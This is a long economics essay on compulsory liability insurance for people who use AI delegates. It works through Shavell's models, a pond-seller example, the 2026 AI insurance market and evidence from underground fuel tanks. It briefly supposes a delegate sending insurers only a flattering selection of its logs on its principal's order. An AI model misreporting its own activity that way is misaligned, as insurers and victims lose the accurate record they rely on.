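On Shavell's figures, a person with $100,000 runs a 1 percent chance of doing $1,000,000 of harm. Uninsured, he expects to lose $1,000, a tenth of the $10,000 in expected harm to others. If the law leads him to buy $500,000 of cover, he pays a premium of $5,000. He also risks losing his remaining $95,000, which adds an expected loss of $950. He will now go ahead only if the activity brings him at least $5,950. Someone who would gain $3,000 gives it up, as he should. Someone who would gain $8,000 still goes ahead, and deterring him would take about $707,000 of cover.

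Compulsory cover also gives him more reason to take care. A step that lowers the risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $100 to him if he is uninsured, but it takes $500 off his premium if he is insured.

For the pond seller, $5 million of cover would cost $50,000 if he skipped the test and $5,000 if he ran it. The test costs $40,000 and saves $45,000 in premiums, so he runs it. Cover for a tenth of the possible damage is therefore enough, and any requirement above about $4.4 million would have the same effect. In general, the required cover has to exceed the cost of the precaution divided by the amount the precaution lowers the probability of damage.

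Stopping a project takes much more cover than making it safer. If no field test existed and the risk stayed at one in a hundred, he ought not to sell the microbe, since the sale would earn him $200,000 but cost the town $500,000 on average. The price of cover alone would deter him only if the law required at least $20 million of it.

Everyone in the model knows the true odds, but a real principal may underestimate the risk. Trout counts the optimism and overconfidence of AI company founders among the distortions that insurance can correct. A pond seller who thinks the chance of disaster is one in a hundred thousand would still have to pay a premium based on the insurer's estimate of one in a hundred.

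### An insurer who can't see

Suppose instead that the insurer cannot tell a tested microbe from an untested one. It can base its premium on what a typical client in the seller's position will do, but it cannot charge a client less for taking more care. It would charge the pond seller $50,000 for $5 million of cover whether or not he tested, correctly expecting him to skip the test. After paying, he would have at most $250,000 to lose, counting the profit. The test would save him $2,250 on average and cost him $40,000. Compulsory cover now makes the project more expensive without giving him enough reason to test, and because his $200,000 profit easily covers the premium, he releases the microbe untested.

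Insurance can also make a person less careful. In Shavell's example of ordinary moral hazard, a person with $200,000 might cause an accident and owe $100,000. With $80,000 of cover he would pay only $20,000 himself, so he has much less reason to avoid the accident.

That doesn't apply to someone who would go bankrupt with or without the policy. A person with $200,000 who might owe $1,000,000 and has $500,000 of cover would still lose everything he owns in an accident. But if the premium was $30,000, he has only $170,000 left to lose, so a precaution that cuts the risk by one percentage point is worth $1,700 to him instead of $2,000. This effect, called premium-related moral hazard, is fairly mild when the premium is small compared with a person's wealth and severe when it takes most of what he has.

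If an insurer covers a person's liability in full and can't observe how careful they are, the person loses the incentive to take care. Shavell reached this conclusion for a single accident in a 2000 paper, but added that in practice a bad claims record raises later premiums, which restores some of the incentive.

Shavell argued that in such cases the state might do better to forbid liability insurance than to require it. Some people buy cover because they dislike risk, and a ban would put all their assets back at stake. Lawmakers already forbid insurance against criminal fines. The economist Polborn objected that a ban can never help, because a judgment-proof person who chooses to insure will buy enough cover to compensate his victim in full. Shavell replied that this is true only if an accident can cause just one amount of harm. A delegate's accidents could cause almost any amount, which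 favours Shavell's argument, though a ban would not affect reckless people who never wanted insurance.

### Bond or policy?

A plain asset requirement, in effect a cash bond, admits only people who own at least a set amount. It doesn't change how anyone it admits behaves, because they had that much to lose already. It only keeps out people with less. (A surety bond falls somewhere between the two, since a holder who must repay the surety keeps his own assets at stake, minus the fee.)

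Shavell proves that when insurers can see care, the best insurance requirement always beats the best bond. Replacing any bond with an insurance requirement whose premium equals the bond excludes the same people, those too poor to pay. Participants whose assets are below the required coverage, *z*, now face an expected bill based on *z* rather than on their assets, so they take more care and give up more of the bad projects.

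When insurers can't observe how careful people are, either a bond or compulsory insurance may work better. In one example where insurance works better, an accident does harm of 100 and has a 0.1 chance of happening whatever anyone does, so the activity costs other people 10 on average. Two-thirds of people would gain 5 from it and one-third would gain 15, so only those who gain 15 should take part. A person with assets *y* expects to lose a tenth of *y*, so those who gain 5 stay out only if they own 50 or more. The best bond is therefore 50, but it also excludes people who would gain 15 and own less than 50. Requiring insurance of 100 costs everybody 10, so only those who gain 15 take part.

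| Assets | No rule | Bond of 50 | Insurance or assets of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | Everyone takes part | Nobody can | Nobody can afford the premium |
| 10 to 50 | Everyone takes part | Nobody can | Only those who gain 15 |
| Over 50 | Only those who gain 15 | Only those who gain 15 | Only those who gain 15 |

The two rules differ in the middle row. If 300 people fall into it, the bond excludes all of them, while insurance admits the 100 whose projects are worth doing. Each of those 100 people adds 5 more than he costs.

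Shavell gets the opposite result in an example where spending 2.49 on care lowers the probability of harm from 0.15 to 0.1. The harm is again 100. Half the people own 20 and half own 50, and in each group half would gain 5 from the activity and half would gain 13. With care, the activity costs 12.49, which is 2.49 for the care plus 10 in expected harm, so only people who gain 13 should take part, and only if they are careful.

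With a bond of 50, people who own 50 take care, because it saves them 0.05 × 50, or 2.50, and costs 2.49. Under compulsory insurance, a low requirement lets in people who own 20, who take no care and cause expected harm of 15 for a gain of at most 13. Keeping them out takes a requirement of about 86.7. But then the people who own 50 must insure too, and the premium leaves them less than 46.4 to lose. Care is now worth no more than 2.32 to them, so they stop taking it, and without care their activity isn't worth doing either.

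This example proves that a bond can work better than compulsory insurance, but not how often it would in practice. The result depends on a margin of one hundredth, between 2.50 and 2.49, and a slightly cheaper precaution would still be taken despite the premium. A $4.4 million bond would give the pond seller reason to run his test, but he has nothing like that sum, so for him the bond amounts to a ban.

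### Why full cover may be too much

Requiring cover for the whole harm can exclude people who should take part in an activity but can't afford the premium. Shavell once supported full cover, at least where insurers can observe care, but in the 2005 paper he explains that his earlier work had overlooked these people. In the case of the $1,000,000 accident, full cover costs $10,000. Someone who would gain $12,000 from the activity ought to take part, but he can't if he owns only $8,000.

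The pond seller comes close to this. His $300,000 includes the season's profit, so he starts with $100,000. The test costs $40,000 and full cover for the tested microbe costs another $50,000, which he can just afford. If he started with $80,000 he could not afford both, even though the tested microbe would leave him and the town together $110,000 better off. Requiring $5 million of cover instead of $50 million would be better in his case, because he would need only $45,000 for the test and the premium, and he would still choose to run the test.

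How much this matters depends on whether people can borrow. A firm can raise money against its expected profit, so Shavell thinks full cover is right for firms that endanger outsiders, provided insurers can observe how careful they are. The pond seller might find a lender too. But an individual may want a delegate to do something that earns no money, and nobody lends against enjoyment alone. One of Shavell's examples of an activity that brings only enjoyment is a drive to the cinema.

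If the required amount, *z*, is less than the full harm, people who already own that much can satisfy the rule without a policy, and they won't buy one. If the law accepted $5 million in assets, a principal with $6 million would never have to show an insurer anything, and he would take only as much care as suits someone with $6 million to lose. A legislature that wants insurers to inspect projects would have to require the rich to buy policies too.

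Shavell also gives a test for whether to have a requirement at all. People who own nothing take no care and always take part. If the average gain from the activity is smaller than the expected harm without care, it is better to keep them out, so some bond is worthwhile. The same holds for insurance if insurers can observe care. If they can't, passing the test isn't enough to justify requiring insurance, because the requirement also pushes people with modest assets into buying policies that make them careless.

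An AI delegate may write a thousand letters for its principal and also release a microbe. Letter-writing would fail this test because its benefits outweigh the harm it causes even when done carelessly, while releasing untested organisms would very probably pass. If everyone who uses a delegate had to carry the same amount of cover, that amount would be too high for writing letters and too low for releasing microbes.

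### When care limits the damage

So far we have assumed that care makes an accident less likely. Sometimes people can do little to prevent an accident but can limit the damage. Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, adapted Shavell's model to this situation, with a fixed probability *p* and a harm *h*(*x*) that shrinks as people spend more on care. They found that people then take either full care or none.

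Suppose a pond has a 1 percent chance of leaking whatever its owner does. A leak does $1,000,000 of damage, or $100,000 if the owner has spent $2,000 on a barrier. The barrier is worth building because it reduces the expected damage by $9,000. An owner with $50,000 would lose all of it either way, so the barrier is worth nothing to him. An owner with $250,000 could pay for the smaller leak in full, but he won't build the barrier either. He expects to lose $2,500 without it and $3,000 with it, counting the $2,000 he spends and the $1,000 he still expects to lose. The two options are equal for an owner with $300,000, and everyone below that threshold takes no care. Kim and Koh's formula for the threshold is *h*(*x*\*) + *x*\*/*p*, where *x*\* is the ideal level of care, *h*(*x*\*) is the damage at that level, and *p* is the chance of an accident.

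In Shavell's version, a person who owns slightly less than the harm takes slightly too little care. Letting him take part does almost no damage, so the best bond is always smaller than the harm. In Kim and Koh's version, a person just below the threshold exposes his neighbours to the full $10,000 of expected damage. If people like him who choose to take part gain less than $10,000 on average, the best bond is $300,000. A bond that size excludes every judgment-proof person and is three times the damage from an accident with a barrier in place.

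A requirement that people can meet with insurance is much easier to satisfy than one that demands a bond. Anyone who can find $3,000 for the premium can get $300,000 of cover, and according to Kim and Koh, everyone who does so will take proper care. They conclude that when the law accepts insurance, it should set the requirement at least as high as the best bond, and sometimes higher, and that society then does at least as well as it would with the bond.

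Kim and Koh's result about care depends on an odd feature of their model: each policy pays a fixed sum after any accident, and the owner keeps whatever the victims don't need. A poor owner with a barrier would collect nearly $300,000 after a leak, pay his neighbours $100,000 and keep the rest. An ordinary liability policy pays only the damages, up to its limit. The barrier then saves money for the insurer, and the owner has a reason to build it only if the insurer can see it and lower his premium. Kim and Koh say that insurance creates no moral hazard in their setting because the chance of an accident is fixed. Ordinary policies would create moral hazard, because the owner's precautions still affect the size of the claim.

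### When the premium stops a reckless person

The insurer has to learn about the precaution before it sells the cover. If clients can pay their debts, Shavell says, it works just as well to investigate after an accident and refuse to pay anyone who broke his promise. This fails with the pond seller. He could promise to run the test, pay $5,000 for $5 million of cover, and then skip the test. If the water went bad, the insurer would refuse the claim and he would lose at most $295,000. With a chance of one in a hundred, his expected loss is less than $3,000, and skipping the test saves him $40,000. The town would collect only what he owns. If the law made insurers pay victims regardless of such promises, insurers would have a strong reason to ask for the test results first.

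Victims must also be able to find him. If the town has an even chance of tracing the microbe to him, the insurer expects to pay half as often and charges half as much. The test then saves him only $22,500 on $5 million of cover, so he skips the test. The requirement would have to rise to about $8.9 million to change his mind. That is still far below the $50 million of possible damage, so there is room to raise it, but a higher requirement shuts out more people who can't afford the premium.

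Cover must be much larger to change a person's choice when the disaster is rare. Suppose a $40,000 precaution cuts the chance of a catastrophe from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred thousand. By the same arithmetic as before, a selfish client would take it only with cover of about $444 million. If the catastrophe would cost $5 billion, the precaution is well worth buying, since it prevents $450,000 of expected harm. But $444 million may be more cover than any insurer will sell to an individual, even before considering harms that nobody could pay for.

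Instead of requiring cover, the law can make someone else liable alongside the principal, as it sometimes does with parents or general contractors. Shavell notes that this puts the assets of both at risk, and that a second party who can observe the risky conduct will insist on care. The company behind the delegate is an obvious candidate, if it has the money. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes many firms that sell legal help from AI systems as young companies with limited funds that are themselves judgment-proof and often restrict their liability by contract. Making one of these firms liable for its customers would add little to what victims could collect.

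Insurers must also be willing to sell. Faure (2006), in *Economic Criteria for Compulsory Insurance*, accepts the argument for making people insure when they could not pay for the harm they cause, provided that insurers can control moral hazard and compete with each other. Under a duty to insure, he writes, the insurer becomes "de facto the licensor of the activity", because it can bar a careless client by refusing cover. He warns that governments may come to depend too heavily on the insurance market. If no insurer will write a policy for released microbes, the careful seller who ran the test is barred along with the reckless one, even though no legislature decided to ban either.

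## How would insurers judge, price and restrict the people they cover?

An insurer that can bar clients has to work out which ones to bar. Suppose the law requires every principal to carry $5 million of cover, and the pond seller applies for it. The specialist AI policies sold in 2026 are for businesses, so the best guide to how an insurer would treat him is how insurers treat companies and drivers.

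### The application

Insurers have traditionally sent applicants a questionnaire once a year and taken the answers on trust. For companies that use AI agents, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends audits, trials on realistic tasks and red teaming, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave. Insurers would repeat these checks as the agent changes.

Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, suggests that insurers find out what authority a company has given its agent, which actions need someone's approval, and which outside systems the agent can alter. Zhu also ranks AI systems by how much they can do on their own. Chatbots that only give advice rank lowest, followed by assistants whose actions a person approves. Above them are agents that browse, buy and send messages unaided, then teams of agents, and finally agents that control robots, vehicles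 or industrial plant. Zhu expects larger and more frequent claims as autonomy increases.

The pond seller would get a misleadingly good score on this scale. It treats human approval as a safeguard, but here the danger comes from the human who approves. It also rates an agent that controls no machinery as less risky than one that runs a factory, yet his delegate can put an organism into a river by emailing a laboratory and paying its invoice. An insurer of principals would need to ask what a delegate can get other people to do. It would also want to know the seller's past claims, his debts and how he responded the last time a delegate warned him.

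He can lie, of course, and his delegate can help him write a convincing application. Insurers may be too trusting already. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half the underwriters at Lloyd's of London, the people who decide which risks to accept, thought their clients managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one business in five claimed to have a mature system for governing autonomous agents. (The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the contrast is only suggestive.)

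### From answers to a premium

To set a premium, the insurer estimates how often clients like the pond seller cause harm and how much the harm costs. On $5 million of cover for the untested microbe, the expected payout is $50,000, as before.

The insurer then adds a charge for its expenses and for the capital it must hold in case losses are much worse than average. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) simulates firms adopting AI. Its simulated insurer starts with recent losses in a firm's industry and adjusts them for the firm's AI supplier and how much the firm depends on AI. It gives extra weight to severe losses and uses a multiplier of 2.95 to add its costs to the premium. The multiplier is a setting in the simulation, not a price charged by a real insurer.

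If an insurer applied the same multiplier to the pond seller's expected payout, it would quote $147,500 without the field test and $14,750 with it. He starts with $100,000, so he couldn't afford to insure the untested microbe. Because the gap between the two premiums would be wider, about $1.5 million of required cover would be enough to give him reason to run the test, instead of $4.4 million. But everyone else would pay the loading too. Someone whose delegate costs strangers $100 a year on average would pay $295.

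All of this depends on the delegate's estimate of one in a hundred. Insurers usually take frequencies from past claims, and there are none for home-designed microbes. The size of AI losses is also hard to predict. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists losses from 812 Canadian dollars, after an airline's chatbot invented a refund policy, to the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement. CSIS concludes that without a stable average, "the premium is a guess".

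Waiting for claims to build up may not help. Trout and colleagues note that the length of task an agent can complete alone is doubling about every four months, so last year's claims came from less capable agents. They propose using an agent's test scores in place of a loss history, then adjusting the price for its safeguards and the sector it works in. They would add a charge for accumulation risk, the chance that a single fault causes many claims at once. That risk is large because three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) addresses the related problem of turning a record of an agent's behaviour into the loss figures an insurance contract needs.

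Insurers can also model how a loss would happen instead of counting past losses, as they do for hurricanes and terrorism, Trout explains in his 2025 article. For the pond seller, they would trace the microbe from the pond to the drain, the river and the town's water intake. Trout looked at four kinds of catastrophe cover and found that insurers price a risk fairly well once they have thought of it, but that risks nobody imagined can ruin them. An insurer could foresee an algae-eating microbe escaping, but a delegate that invents a new project every week will sooner or later do something that no insurer has modeled.

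Test scores mostly measure how often an agent fails at its job, so they would not reveal a problem with the pond seller's delegate, which does its job well. A more useful test for insuring principals would give the delegate reckless orders and count how many it carries out. An insurer could run that test once for each version of a delegate and use the result for every client who has that version, but it would still have to learn which clients give reckless orders.

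### What the delegate's logs would show

The delegate's activity logs would contain the estimate of one in a hundred, the delegate's warning and the order to skip the test. With access to these logs, the insurer could price each project as it came up instead of guessing at a year's projects in advance.

Monitoring has made some drivers safer. Trout cites a study of American motor insurance in which safer drivers were more willing to let their insurer track them in return for a possible discount, and then became 30 percent safer still. A reckless principal, unlike these drivers, would not volunteer to be monitored.

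Price competition can still lead most clients to share their logs voluntarily. Suppose an insurer sells $5 million of cover each to 100 pond sellers, of whom 80 run field tests and 20 don't. If it can't tell them apart, the fair premium is $14,000 each. The insurer then offers a $5,000 premium to anyone whose logs show a completed test, and all 80 careful sellers gain by accepting. Anyone who declines probably hasn't run a test, so the insurer charges them $50,000. At that price, the other 20 would save money by running the test and sharing their logs too.

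This works only if the insurer gets complete and accurate logs, and the system that keeps them works for the client. The pond seller could tell his delegate to send only a flattering selection, because the insurer might later use the full record to reject his claim and the town's lawyers might demand a copy. A loyal delegate would point out these risks to him. Developers could build delegates that report to insurers whatever their principals say, but a principal who knew that would use a different system for his doubtful projects.

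Trout and colleagues expect that insurers will eventually get usage data straight from the companies that supply AI models and cloud computing, so clients would no longer control the logs. But some people run agents on their own machines. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes OpenClaw, a program that lets people command an AI agent on their own computer through apps such as WhatsApp. By March 2026, more than 260,000 people had bookmarked its code on GitHub. Hu and Chen's sealed processors could show that nobody had tampered with a log, but they couldn't show what the pond seller did with a second delegate.

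An insurer could manage with much less than the full logs. If the laboratory that ran the field test sent its results straight to the insurer, the insurer would have the information it most needed without reading any messages. This works only if the insurer thought to ask about a field test, so the problem of unimagined risks remains.

### After the insurer says yes

Once the policy is in force, the insurer can still influence the seller in several ways. The simplest is a deductible. If his deductible were $10,000 and the microbe killed $20,000 worth of a neighbour's fish, he would pay the first $10,000 himself, which gives him some reason to be careful about fish. The deductible gives him no extra reason to protect the town's water, because contaminating it would cost him everything he owns anyway.

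The insurer can attach conditions instead, such as a passed test before any release, and cancel the policy if he breaks them. AI policies for companies already have conditions. According to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, some cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude systems that the client can't explain. Under terms like these, an overnight update to the pond seller's delegate could leave him uninsured without his noticing. A law on compulsory cover would have to specify whether the insurer must still pay the town.

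An insurer can investigate and contest a claim. Before insurers settle a major claim, Trout and colleagues want them to require a technical report on what the agent did. They add that without adequate logs, an insurer can't enforce an exclusion, such as one for losses that began with the model's supplier.

Some liability policies cover any incident during the policy year, however late the victim claims, while others cover only claims that victims make during that year. If the seller had the second kind and let it lapse in December, and the town traced the contamination to him in February, no insurer would pay.

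At renewal, an insurer usually raises the price for a client who has had claims. This works for drivers, who have many small accidents, but a claims record is almost no help in judging the risk of rare disasters. Suppose an insurer believes that one client in five skips field tests, and each client releases one new microbe a year. Even clients who never test have about a 90 percent chance of going ten years without a disaster. So after ten years without a claim from a particular client, the chance that the client skips tests has fallen only from 20 percent to 18.6 percent.

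An insurer would learn much more from a near miss, an event that did little damage but could easily have been a catastrophe. Trout and colleagues want insurers to pool reports of near misses as well as claims. But if reporting near misses can raise clients' premiums, clients have a reason to hide them.

### Do insurers make people more careful?

Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that insurers use these tools to reduce moral hazard. As Trout summarises their reasoning, an insurer that has sold a policy at a fixed price keeps whatever it saves by preventing an accident. Lower losses also let it cut premiums and win customers. A client who agrees to inspections also shows that he is probably a good risk.

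The law professors Abraham and Schwarcz argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often do much less than this. Trout reports their argument that competition weakens the incentive. If one insurer pays an expert to teach the pond seller safe methods, a rival that paid nothing for the training can offer the now safer seller a lower premium. Abraham and Schwarcz also argue that a deductible is just the part of a loss that isn't insured, so it shouldn't count as a way that insurance improves safety. Trout answers that even a small deductible can change behaviour by more than its size suggests.

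Trout thinks the worst failure is that a liability insurer, which pays only for harm proved in court, can save money by making harm harder to prove instead of preventing it. It will tend to choose whichever is cheaper. He cites research on insurers that coached employers to avoid discrimination suits rather than discrimination itself, and on cyber insurers that hired lawyers who hid damaging findings. Deleting a log would cost the pond seller's insurer far less than a $40,000 field test.

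Trout thinks strict liability helps, because lawyers have less to argue about when fault is irrelevant. It would help only partly in the pond seller's case. His insurer would no longer gain by hiding the order to skip the test, since he would owe the money even if he had been careful, but it would still gain by hiding the evidence that the microbe was his.

In his article, Trout tries to work out when the good effects of insurance outweigh the bad ones. If people could pay for all the harm they caused, judged the odds correctly and faced reliable courts, they would take the right amount of care without insurance, and buying it could only make them careless. Insurance can reduce harm only if something has already distorted their choices, such as a lack of assets, overconfidence, pressure from competitors or the hope of a government bailout. The larger these distortions, the more harm insurance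 could prevent.

He then asks how much of that good insurers would achieve in practice, and whether it would outweigh the moral hazard. That depends on the client, the risk, the insurer and the market.

The pond seller is an excellent candidate under the first part of this test. He can't pay for the damage, he is probably too optimistic, and his victims are strangers. Trout sees a larger role for insurers in accidents that hurt strangers than in those that hurt customers, because customers can punish a dangerous seller by going elsewhere.

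Trout cites research on consumers who insure themselves against small product accidents, which found that insurers rarely put in much effort because there are too many consumers, they differ too much, and they are bad at collecting the information insurers need. Insurance insiders told him that policies above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of attention, so a $5 million policy for a man with a pond business would get very little. AI might change this, since an insurer could have its own systems read a million clients' logs at little cost, but that is a guess that the research Trout cites doesn't test.

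Trout says scholars agree that mutuals, which belong to their policyholders, are better at preventing losses than insurers owned by investors. Members watch one another, and savings come back to them. Even the sceptics accept that specialist insurers can do well. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, employs nuclear engineers to inspect power plants and adjusts its premiums to what they find. A mutual of pond sellers might know a good deal about ponds, but it would know less about what a delegate does for its members in their other businesses.

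Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents, according to Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reported that AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. AIUC didn't fund Trout's article, but it did lead *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which in 2026 called for more testing and more AI insurance, both of which suit its business.

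His article's advice on compulsory insurance is harder to explain by self-interest. He rejects a broad mandate requiring many AI developers and users to carry modest cover, although it would bring firms like his employer more customers. He expects that insurers under such a mandate would compete on price, exclude catastrophes and do little to prevent losses. He prefers a narrow mandate requiring only the few most advanced developers to carry very large policies, of perhaps $2 billion or more, for specified catastrophes.

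Requiring everyone with a delegate to carry $5 million of cover looks much more like the mandate he rejects. He was thinking of companies, many of which can pay for ordinary accidents. A rule for individuals would do more good because so many of them can't pay. But his reasons for expecting insurers to make little effort apply even more strongly to individuals.

### What insurers were selling in late 2026

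Insurers have been reluctant to cover AI risks. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that W. R. Berkley had filed an exclusion for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. On 1 January 2026 the Insurance Services Office's standard exclusion of generative AI from companies' general liability policies took effect. The office, a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, writes policy wording for much of the American industry. CSIS describes both exclusions and cites an April 2026 report by The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damages.

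Many insurers have obtained the right to exclude AI from their coverage but have not yet used it. Bloomberg Law cites a review that found 2,369 generative AI exclusions filed across 49 states by mid-2026, but it calls the rollout limited. AIG told regulators that claims from generative AI would probably increase, then said it had no current plans to apply its exclusion. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, an October 2026 Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, lists Chubb as another insurer with the option. By then Verisk was also considering exclusions for AI agents.

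Insurers can also narrow cover less visibly, through definitions and application questions, and the law firm Fenwick warns clients renewing in 2026 to check these as well as the exclusions. Brokers, who negotiate for buyers, have objected to AI exclusions. In October 2026 the head of insurance broking at Marsh, the largest broker, wrote to insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that Marsh would advise clients to look elsewhere. Marsh's chief executive gave a similar warning that month (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

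Most cover for AI is currently "silent", meaning that the policy neither mentions nor excludes AI. Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent as of March 2026. Insurers collect no premium for this cover and may not know they are providing it. A mid-2025 survey of Lloyd's market participants, quoted by CSIS, found that "insurers are remote to insureds' use of AI".

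A specialist market has started to grow beside the old policies:

| Insurer | What it offers companies | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Pays if an AI model misses an agreed level of accuracy; up to $50 million | Since 2018; limit as of October 2026 |
| Testudo | Covers lawsuits over generative AI | Launched January 2026 |
| CFC | Adds explicit AI cover to seven kinds of policy | June 2026 |
| Armilla | Covers poor performance, false output and breaches of regulation; up to $25 million | As of mid-2026 |
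| AIUC | Covers AI agents; up to $50 million | As of mid-2026 |
| Cowbell | Covers small and medium-sized American businesses that use agents | On sale from 1 January 2027 |

The Cowbell policy comes closest to fitting the pond seller because he runs a small business. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* lists claims for bodily injury and property damage among those it covers. The policy applies when an AI system exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval, exposes data or produces inaccurate or unsafe output. The pond seller's delegate had his approval for everything it did and gave him exactly what he asked for, so Cowbell might argue that none of these conditions was met.

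Insurers also prefer clients who control their own AI. An add-on that AXA XL launched in October 2024 covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT. CSIS explains that an underwriter can inspect a client's own model much more easily than a rented one. Nearly every principal would rent a model. If a legislature required personal cover for delegates now, principals would find hardly anyone selling it.

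### The burden on people who mean no harm

Most principals would never release a microbe, but they would have to deal with the same insurers. The 80 careful pond sellers get their $5,000 premium by handing over their delegates' logs. A careful seller who refuses for the sake of privacy would pay $50,000, the same as a reckless one. Unlike a car tracker, which records how someone drives, a delegate's logs could include the seller's illnesses, debts and quarrels with his wife. Because cover is compulsory, it is hard to say that a seller who hands over his logs does so freely.

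Monitoring also produces false alarms. Suppose 100 of an insurer's 100,000 clients are planning something reckless. If its software flags 95 percent of them and 1 percent of everyone else, it will flag 95 reckless people and 999 harmless ones. If the insurer refuses them all, about ten of every eleven people it turns away will have done nothing wrong. An applicant whom a public agency refuses can usually appeal, but CSIS observes that insurers are "neither democratically accountable nor required to weigh public interests" beyond their own losses.

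An insurer might also prefer not to collect information about its clients. The Overcoming Bias reader who thought vouchers would help their clients get away with crimes also raised this problem. If a bounty hunter can force a voucher to hand over its client's emails, the voucher is safer if it never collects them. The reader pointed out that companies already destroy old documents for this reason, and joked that vouchers would offer a discount to clients who had their fingerprints removed.

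A voucher can lose money by monitoring a client even when monitoring prevents crimes, because the logs it keeps also make crimes easier to prove. Suppose a voucher that ignores a client's logs faces a 2 percent chance that he commits a crime and a 40 percent chance that somebody then proves it. It expects to pay 0.8 percent of the fine. If reading and storing the logs halves the chance of a crime but raises the chance of proof to 90 percent, it expects to pay 0.9 percent.

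Hanson's rule that fines rise with privacy reverses this result. If the fine is the harm divided by the chance of proof, the voucher expects to pay 2 percent of the harm when it ignores the logs and 1 percent when it reads them, so it gains by reading them.

An honest client never pays the fine, so raising it costs him nothing directly. But keeping his privacy raises his premium, because the insurer can't tell that he is honest.

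People with little money or a criminal record would have the most trouble getting cover. An insurer may refuse an applicant with an old fraud conviction, or quote a price he can't pay. Hanson suggests that the state could subsidise premiums, or offer its own insurance, for "poor ex-cons for which we feel sorry". Others might have to work for a time on isolated ships or in mining or logging camps, where they would have few chances to commit crimes. He would also let fines vary with wealth, so that rich people couldn't buy the right to offend.

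The form of the subsidy greatly affects safety. If the state paid 80 percent of the pond seller's premium, he would owe $10,000 without the test and $1,000 with it. The test would save him $9,000 but cost $40,000, so he would skip it. A flat grant of $5,000 would preserve the full $45,000 difference, so he would take the test. The grant would also cover the whole premium of anyone who tests.

If a public insurer charged what each client's risk warranted, many poor people still couldn't pay. If it charged less, it would attract the riskiest clients, and taxpayers would cover the losses. But it could help people whom private insurers had refused out of prejudice or because software had flagged them by mistake.

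The work camps drew sharp criticism too. A comment under the post objected that Hanson's wording makes it an act of pity not to force people into labour when they can't pay a premium, as if they had no right to be left free in the first place. That is a serious objection to a scheme that applies to everyone from birth. (Hanson would have parents buy cover for their children.)

A rule about delegates could be gentler, because it can restrict the machine rather than the person. Someone who can't get $5 million of cover might still use a delegate that writes letters and books appointments but can't hire laboratories or spend more than a small sum. That delegate would need very little cover, and its principal would keep his freedom of movement and most of his privacy. But he would find it hard to start a business with it, while a richer neighbour with the same record could buy the cover and use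 a delegate without those limits.

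## Has compulsory cover reduced harm where it has been tried?

No government is known to require people to insure their AI delegates, so the evidence has to come from activities where cover is already compulsory. Such a rule can reduce harm because some people give up the activity when they can't get or afford cover, and others carry on more carefully. The town's water is safer whether the pond seller abandons his microbe or runs the field test before selling it, but only the second gives his customers a useful product.

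### Prices that follow the risk

The closest match to the pond seller's case is a leaking underground fuel tank. The petrol can reach the groundwater and force a town to close its wells. Federal rules issued in 1988 require the owners of underground tanks, mostly filling stations, to have at least $1 million of cover for each leak. They can buy it from an insurer or join a public fund if their state runs one.

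Michigan, Illinois and Indiana all set up funds to cover claims from fuel tank owners. A fund typically charged $100 a year for each tank, whatever its age or condition, and a tax on fuel paid for the rest. By the mid-1990s claims had made the Michigan and Illinois funds insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund open. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance.

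The private insurers charged according to risk. As of 2004, Zurich's basic price ran from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank at least 35 years old. The company gave a 10 percent discount for an advanced leak detector and added 10 to 20 percent after a leak.

*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2009) uses the states' records of about 236,000 tanks to compare leaks before and after Michigan's switch. The table shows reported leaks per 100 stations per year. The rates in the first two rows are lower because they count every station on record, including those that had closed.

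| Stations | 1990–1994 | 1996–2003 |
|---|---|---|
| All, Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 |
| All, Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 |
| Open throughout, Michigan | 8.08 | 3.51 |
| Open throughout, Illinois | 6.27 | 3.72 |
| Open throughout, Indiana | 6.04 | 3.84 |

Leaks fell by 3.95 per 100 stations in Michigan and by 2.42 in Illinois. Michigan's additional drop of 1.53 is 23 percent of its starting rate. Yin and colleagues estimate that this amounts to about 400 fewer leaks a year, or 3,200 over eight years. At an average clean-up cost of $125,000, avoiding those leaks saved roughly $400 million.

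Leaks also fell substantially in Illinois, which kept its fund. Federal rules required owners everywhere to fit leak detectors by the end of 1993 and protect old tanks against corrosion by the end of 1998. More than half the stations in all three states also closed. If Illinois is a fair guide, about three-fifths of Michigan's improvement would have happened without private insurance.

Yin and colleagues also separated the two effects. About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from stations that stayed open. Those stations got rid of more tanks than their counterparts in the other states, especially old ones. The other half came from stations that closed. Michigan did not lose a larger share of its stations than Illinois, but it lost worse ones. The Michigan stations that eventually closed had leaked at a rate of 18.11 per 100 while they were open, against 10.07 in Illinois.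 (Compared with Indiana, the stations that stayed open account for less than half.)

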